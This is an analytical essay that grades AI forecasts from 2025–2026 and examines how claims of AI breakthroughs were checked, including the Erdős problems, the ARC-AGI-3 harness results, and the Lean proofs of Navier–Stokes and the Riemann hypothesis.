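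Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders, he writes, were the main group to be too optimistic, "and only a little". This ranking is useful but informal. Todd chose the questions, included himself among the forecasters, and mostly counted whether forecasts were too fast or too slow instead of scoring the probabilities.

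Mathematics produced the biggest surprises. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by December 2027. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026. In late November, the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the computer accepts the proof, people mainly have to confirm that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions.

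### Cotra's ten milestones

Benchmark scores are convenient to forecast, but few people care about them for their own sake. In January 2026 Cotra instead made forecasts about ten concrete tasks, two in each of five areas. She gave about an 80% chance that AI would be able to do the easier task in each pair by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for the harder one. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) gives her assessment as of 13 August, which she made with a lot of help from two AI models.

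| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old: done | Win at *Slay the Spire 2* as often as a top player with 50 hours' practice: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of roughly festival standard: not done |
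| Game design | Make a trashy but playable visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

Cotra estimates that AI is reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted, but her table only weakly supports this. If her probabilities were right, five of the ten tasks would be done by December, so about three should have been done by mid-August, assuming a steady rate. AI had done four by then on a generous count, but only two of those are beyond dispute, and counting just those two would put it behind schedule.

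The results are clearer by area than in total. AI agents had found computer-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematical questions. Nobody had documented an AI organising a birthday party from start to finish, although Cotra thought the necessary capabilities all existed. She expected poor reliability and judgement to matter much more in a project like a wedding, where an agent has to deal with caterers and photographers for months.

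### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's forecasts in *AI 2027* were more aggressive than almost any others. In February 2026, the project graded its own predictions by comparing the pace of real progress with the scenario's (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). A pace of 0.5 would mean the world had taken a year to go as far as the scenario went in six months.

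They put the overall pace at about 65%. The parts varied widely:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the $18 billion forecast.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after the scenario had the leading company reaching it.
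- AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario said it would, mainly because the two men now thought that the speed-up in early 2025 had been smaller than they first believed.

Progress on METR's time horizon could count as well behind the forecast or on pace, depending on which version of the forecast is used. The graph that the project published with the scenario contained an error and showed much faster progress than the model had predicted. Actual progress was 66% as fast as on that graph, and 104% as fast as in a corrected version of the same forecast.

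The 65% also depends on how the grades are averaged. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to stop those seven from dominating the result. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75%. Their choice seems fair, and it lowered the score of their own forecast.

If AI progressed at 65% of the scenario's pace, the events the scenario set in 2027, when AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. The estimated pace rose to 75% in a note that Lifland and Kokotajlo added in July 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%. By September, the AI company with the most revenue was bringing in around $65 billion a year, according to Todd, compared with $38 billion in the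 scenario.

In November METR published a study of Anthropic, based on access to the company's internal information. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive of their forecasts. They all now expect that an AI able to replace a leading company's entire research staff will probably arrive during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

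That is a big revision to make largely because of one report. Anthropic had METR redact some of the findings that mattered most to its conclusions, so outsiders can't check them. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that much of the acceleration could come from higher spending. Zvi, however, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the result should have surprised nobody, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had itself reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Until the evidence is public, it is too early to conclude that this AI Futures Project forecast was too cautious.

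### Company leaders, commentators and sceptics

Public statements are harder to score than contest answers because the speaker chooses the wording and can change it later. Todd suggests expecting anything AI company leaders say will happen within six months to take six to 18 months. He calls such forecasts only slightly too optimistic, but a threefold delay matters a lot over longer periods.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has moved his date for general AI several times within a year. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he said in December 2025 that it could be five to ten years away. In May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or possibly sooner, and in October he said 2028 or 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*. Todd's rule of thumb, if it applied to a forecast of two or three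 years, would give a range of 2028 to 2035, which roughly matches Hassabis's December estimate.

His estimate has one advantage over a bare announcement, because in April he had listed problems that researchers still have to solve, including learning continuously from experience, keeping track of information over long tasks, and reasoning without basic mistakes. He has acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to get governments and economists to take the subject seriously. That aim is understandable, but it makes the dates weaker evidence of what he believes.

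According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics. When Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI, called it "pure fantasy". Marcus gave no probability, so nobody can score his judgement exactly, but what Schmidt predicted had largely happened within about 15 months.

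The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, another sceptic, changed his mind in public. Cotra and Piper quote him saying that he had expected to wait "hundreds of years" for anything remotely like a human mind. By 2023 he said the accelerating progress had caught him completely off guard. He abandoned his forecast because of advances such as programs that could translate well and write poetry. The forecast hasn't failed, because hundreds of years haven't passed and people still disagree about how closely language models resemble minds.

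The State of AI Report (2026) has a longer record than any of these people. Each year since 2018 it has published about ten predictions for the next twelve months and graded the previous set. Of the 69 graded so far, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Many were about unusual events, such as a particular company deal falling through. A 48% success rate would be poor for safer predictions. With half credit for partial successes, the predictions scored 75% on what AI companies and their customers would do, but only 38% each on investment and geopolitics.

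The report's writers say that most of their failed predictions were wrong about timing more than direction. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, which happened by 2022. Their description is fair, but it is also a tempting excuse, because almost any prediction of change will eventually look right if its deadline is ignored. They sensibly counted this one as wrong.

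Several of the boldest forecasts are still open.

| Forecast | Due | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| General AI by 2027, from the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* | End of 2027 | Depends on the definition |
| AI that could replace all of a leading company's researchers (AI Futures Project) | 2027 | Whether the company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI |
| General AI (Hassabis) | 2028 or 2029 | No agreed test |
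| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that general AI exists (2022 tournament: 1% from superforecasters, 9% from specialists) | 2030 | Bostrom's word |

The Bostrom question will be the easiest to resolve, though it looks eccentric. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the essay's other major predictions to make the first row easier to check. It rates three as on track and one, that freely available models would fade, as clearly wrong. Two more are open, and two are too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

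### Work and the economy

The writer Richard Hanania separates the prediction that AI will get much better very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks people who made the first were clearly right, which makes it more puzzling that growth, job losses and daily life have changed so little. Todd, like most other forecasters, had expected most of the economy to carry on much as normal for a while, and he thinks it has so far.

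Revenue doesn't fit neatly on either side of this division. Customers were paying AI companies several times as much as a year earlier, so they evidently found the products useful. But revenue of $100 billion a year is only about 0.1% of the world economy. It can grow fivefold without showing up in national statistics, so forecasts about revenue and GDP need not fail together.

It is also surprisingly hard to tell how much AI helps people with their work. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source programmers took longer on tasks with the AI tools of early 2025 than on tasks without them. A later METR study found that AI tools made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of four times.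 The AI Futures Project suspects that they overestimate it, though some of the difference from METR's results could be real, since Anthropic's staff had better models and more practice with them.

Forecasters therefore have less precise data on economic effects than on test scores. They can look up a FrontierMath score to a tenth of a point, but estimates of AI's effect on a programmer's output range from almost none to a fourfold increase.

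### Do the tests overstate performance at work?

Naam reports that the 80% horizon for real work, meaning the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, is only 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. These figures suggest that the forecasts were accurate about something other than AI's ability to do real work. Naam also says that *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

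OpenAI published its first figures of this kind in September 2026, covering January to July, and a longer series in November. The series covers several months, so Naam can examine growth as well as level. He finds that the 80% horizon on real tasks at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than it would under either the scenario or METR's trend. The slower growth matters more than the hundredfold gap, because a constant gap would only delay the forecast dates.

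The growth may also be slow because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their models, whereas METR gives every model the same ones. As models improve, people are likely to give them harder work. The tasks researchers delegate in October may be harder for a model than those they delegated in June, even if both would take a person 15 minutes, so the success rate could stay flat while the model gets better. A fair comparison would give each new model the same sample of real tasks.

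The short horizons are also difficult to interpret for a statistical reason. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 benchmark tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If OpenAI's and Google's tasks follow the same pattern, a small improvement could lift their models' horizons from nine or 16 minutes to half an hour, after which progress would look slower.

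METR has partly addressed the problem that Naam describes, though not in reply to him. It updated its benchmark in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities were still growing exponentially on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

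The AI Futures Project had moved away from the time horizon before Naam's article appeared. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their original method had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knew what horizon would correspond to fully automated coding. They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on revenue, and found that all three gave similar dates. Naam's evidence is therefore a stronger objection to the 2025 scenario than to the project's current forecasts. It is still relevant to the current forecasts, because a model that fails a fifth of the time on 16-minute research tasks seems unlikely to replace researchers soon.

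The two sides also rely on evidence from different companies. The best evidence for slow progress on real work comes from OpenAI and Google, while the best evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable success rates. Naam calls that irresponsible for a company that makes such strong claims about how much AI is speeding up its own work. If Anthropic released the same monthly figures as OpenAI, outsiders could see whether its models are much better at research or its staff are just more impressed by them.

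## How claims to have built a general system are tested

No test of general AI is widely accepted, so specialists mostly check narrower claims that people offer as evidence for it. For example, a company may announce that its model has solved a famous problem or learned an unfamiliar game as fast as a person. In 2025 and 2026, some of these claims proved false when an expert checked them, and others were true but less significant than the headlines suggested.

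### Ten problems that somebody had already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many hard problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, tracks on a website. In October 2025, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

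Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had found published papers, unknown to Bloom, that solved the problems. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site means only that he doesn't know of a solution himself. Weil deleted his post.

Sellke accurately described the problems as "listed as open", but Weil changed this to "previously unsolved", which was false. He could have avoided the mistake by asking Bloom first. Finding a forgotten paper is useful to mathematicians, but it shows that a model is good at searching, not that it can invent a proof.

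OpenAI was more careful in May 2026, when it announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. It published supporting remarks from several mathematicians, including Bloom, on the same day, according to *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026).

### One model with two scores

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one harness (the software around a model in a test) and 99.9% with another. The benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to explore, work out how each game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games.

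*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, describes both harnesses. A model plays a game over many separate requests. With the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it selects, like a person exploring a maze who remembers only what is in her notebook. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work.

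| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest with the Standard harness. News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. This was misleading because Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and corrects the outlet's own coverage. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, so the fair comparison still shows an eightfold increase.

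Weeks earlier, in July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that two changes to the harness, keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation, tripled Sol's score. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, says its product raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%, but it ran that test itself, so its figure is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's.

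The higher score was legitimate, because neither feature gives the model any information about the games, and people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The 99.9% is probably the better guide to what Astra can do for a customer, while the 62.7% is better for comparing it with other companies' models. ARC Prize is stricter about a third harness, in which Astra could write and run its own code. It attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the people it tested had no such tools.

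ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, Astra, using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the median for people who finished the level. This contradicted ARC Prize's forecast that machines would continue to need more actions than people.

ARC Prize still didn't call Astra general AI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people learn to do. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't prove general AI, so it wasn't changing its standard after seeing the result.

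### What a Lean proof establishes

OpenAI's biggest claim of 2026 concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium problems is whether a flow that starts smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found a proof that this can happen, 88 hours after the first agents started. Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

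Lean's checker has a small core, the kernel, that tests every step of a proof against basic axioms. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. If the check succeeds, the statement at the top of the file follows from the axioms, so nobody has to read the proof or trust the model that wrote it.

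Lean's kernel can check a proof, but people have to confirm that the statement it proves is the one they care about. For example, a Lean file could prove that every whole number that is both even and odd is greater than a million. The kernel would accept the proof because no such numbers exist, but the result would be worthless. A similar mistake among hundreds of technical definitions would be much harder to spot.

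The official Navier–Stokes problem can be resolved by proving any one of four statements, labelled A to D. Under A and B, a flow with no outside force stays smooth. Under C and D, a flow can break down, but a smooth outside force may act on it. OpenAI's system proved C and D, which satisfies the official wording, but many mathematicians care more about whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls the outside force a controversial loophole.

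On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper that claims to settle the unforced version as well. Five days later they had not yet released a numerical certificate that their proof depends on, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

A successful Lean check also doesn't show that the paper published alongside it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave Astra a proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The claim is true, but their proof deliberately factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of the correct (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors. Anyone who saw only that the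 Lean code had passed might think the original proof was sound.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. In one place, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the Lean code uses five and so proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. They don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

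That is reassuring about the theorem, but mathematicians learn from the paper. Several experts who read it concluded that the proof doesn't follow the earlier Spanish work OpenAI had linked it to. One of them, Gonzalo Cao-Labora, suggested that OpenAI had published before it understood what its model had done, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, a Chinese summary of *Scientific American*'s reporting.

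The amount of material makes this harder. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and said that results without one could contain errors. IT之家 puts the number of results at about 400 and reports that mathematicians expect to need years to digest them. So for most of these manuscripts, readers can at best know that a statement is true, but not yet whether it is interesting or whether the written argument for it works.

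Later that month OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem, which asks for proof that Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound and predicts no massless particles. Its model addressed only the soundness. Five outside physicists checked that the Lean statement matched that part of the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. But they had not released the 1,147-page written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

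The Riemann hypothesis has had the most thorough checking. Alpöge released his proof on 20 November as Lean code with a four-page note. Volunteers tested it against four criteria that a blog about Lean had published eight days earlier, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it met them all:

- the statement is right, because it is the one that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, the standard library of Lean mathematics;
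- the code compiles without errors, as dozens of people have confirmed;
- two independent tools agree that the theorem proved is exactly that statement;
- several independently written checkers accept the proof.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT also found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to the Hong Kong news report *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026). On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

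The Riemann hypothesis is almost certainly true, but nobody can yet explain why. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that Alpöge admits he doesn't fully understand. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

### Who discovered the enzyme

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery made with "only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for a closer look, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

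One agent found short repeated pieces of DNA next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. One gene codes for a known enzyme and the other for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART. The company doesn't know what ART does, and other scientists had not reviewed its results when it announced them.

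Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then told *The New York Times* that his team had been studying the same system for four years. He said that for the last three, the team had used Anthropic's models and had given the models important unpublished findings about the enzyme. Mestre wants to know whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or drew partly on his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that Claude doesn't train on what users type, and that the company's biologists can't see those records. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* summarizes both accounts in Turkish.

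The two accounts are compatible, since one laboratory can know about a system that is missing from the literature. If Anthropic is right about the training data, Mestre's four years of work even support its claim, because the agents would have independently picked out something that specialists thought worth studying. If some of his findings reached the model, the agents had help that Anthropic's own scientists may not have known about. Outsiders can't tell which is true without access to the training data.

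Buckmaster raised the same worry about Navier–Stokes, because he and Alpöge had used OpenAI's tools for related research. OpenAI at first said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use had improved its models. Two days later it said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the result, including through training. The company may well be right, but again nobody outside it can check.

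### Adding up ten abilities

Each of these claims, even if correct, covers only one kind of work. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure generality directly by adapting the tests that psychologists use on people, and published results for two models.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
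| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in two years, but three of the ten scores didn't change. Nobody seems to have published a full set of scores for a later model, so the scale can't be used to tell whether models like Astra have filled the gaps. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the 2025 figures.

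Hendrycks and colleagues gave the abilities equal weight to reward breadth. The score therefore depends on how the list is divided, though two other divisions would change GPT-5's result only slightly. Long-term memory counts twice because storing and retrieving are separate items. If they were one item, scored at the average of the two, GPT-5 would get 61%. The November paper puts five abilities under accumulated knowledge, three under fluid reasoning, and sight and hearing in neither group. If sight and hearing were treated as a third group and all three groups counted equally, GPT-5 would get 54%.

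Adding up the scores at all is more questionable. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain average lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. A system with full marks on five abilities and zero on the other five gets 50%, and so does one with half marks on all ten, though they would be very different to work with. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The second system would still get 50%, but the first would get zero. That is too harsh, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, which would hide the progress between them.

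The skills the list omits, notably physical ones, matter as much as those it includes. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a formula in which perception and movement count for half the score, so a program with perfect reasoning and no body could never score above 50%. The choice between the two formulas depends on what people mean by general AI, so better tests won't settle it.

### Does general AI already exist?

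In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues make the most prominent case that it does. They argue that people should judge machines as they judge each other, by what they do. No single test proves that a colleague is intelligent, but we become more confident as she passes harder ones.

Chen and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence for general intelligence, according to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, where three of the four authors work. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues think that current models meet the first two levels, and they see no reason to demand the third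 of a machine, because few people reach it. They also think many features of human thought are not essential to intelligence. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

This is a serious argument, and it has become stronger since February because the proofs that models found later in the year come close to the third level, at least in mathematics. The argument is also right that critics often apply a double standard, demanding abilities of machines that most people don't have.

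*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical reply, accepts that current AI can do clever things in many areas but objects that the work it answers conflates "general intelligence" with "artificial general intelligence". The two can differ. A bright teenager, for example, has general intelligence, but few people would say she can do the range of intellectual tasks that adults do.

The strongest argument against the claim is that Olympiad medals are much weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a teenager. A person who passes a medical exam can almost certainly also remember last week's patients and recognize when a case is beyond her ability. We infer those abilities from the exam because they usually go together in people, but in machines they often don't, as chess programs showed decades ago. GPT-5's gap between mathematics and memory would be extraordinary in a healthy adult.

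A person with severe amnesia is still intelligent, as defenders can reply, but she couldn't do most jobs without a lot of help. If general AI means a machine that can do the range of intellectual tasks people can do, it must be able to learn from experience and carry out work that lasts for weeks. The evidence on both still counts against current systems, though the memory score dates from 2025 and could be out of date. Chen and colleagues are right that general AI exists if the term means broad competence in conversation and on hard problems with clear answers.

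### The questions that exposed weak claims

People could have caught most of the problems in these cases by asking who chose the tasks, what help the system had, what it failed at, and who else had repeated the result.

Asking what help the systems had revealed the most problems. GPT-5 had the published solutions to the Erdős problems, and Astra's higher score depended on keeping its earlier reasoning. Staff also steered OpenAI's agents by moving agents to Navier–Stokes from other Millennium problems, giving them the solution to a related problem, and using another program to pool the most useful ideas from different groups. This help doesn't make the proof less valid, but it does make the proof weaker evidence of what the agents could do alone.

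The choice of tasks mattered most for ARC-AGI-3 and the Riemann hypothesis, which other people had set as tasks before the companies attempted them. In the enzyme search, Anthropic chose the database and the agents chose which leads to follow, so nobody had defined in advance what would count as a discovery.

Companies disclosed the least about their failures. OpenAI tried its system on every open Millennium problem and several other problems. The agents sent 4.9 million messages, 2.7 million of them on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI reported one other success, on the related Euler equations, but did not say how the agents did on the rest. Anthropic's agents picked out 20 groups of genes, but the announcement covers only one. When a company describes only its successes, readers can't tell whether its system succeeds 5% of the time or nearly always.

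A proof that independent checkers have accepted establishes its theorem even if the model could never find it again, but a claim about the model's ability needs repeated attempts. ARC Prize ran Astra with the Provider Adapter at six reasoning settings, and every score was above 96%, so the 99.9% wasn't a fluke. Nobody has done anything similar for Navier–Stokes. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, says that controlled comparisons with thousands of agents are very expensive, so the company doesn't know how much better 10,000 agents are than 1,000. He guesses that having agents work together accounted for less than 10% of the success.
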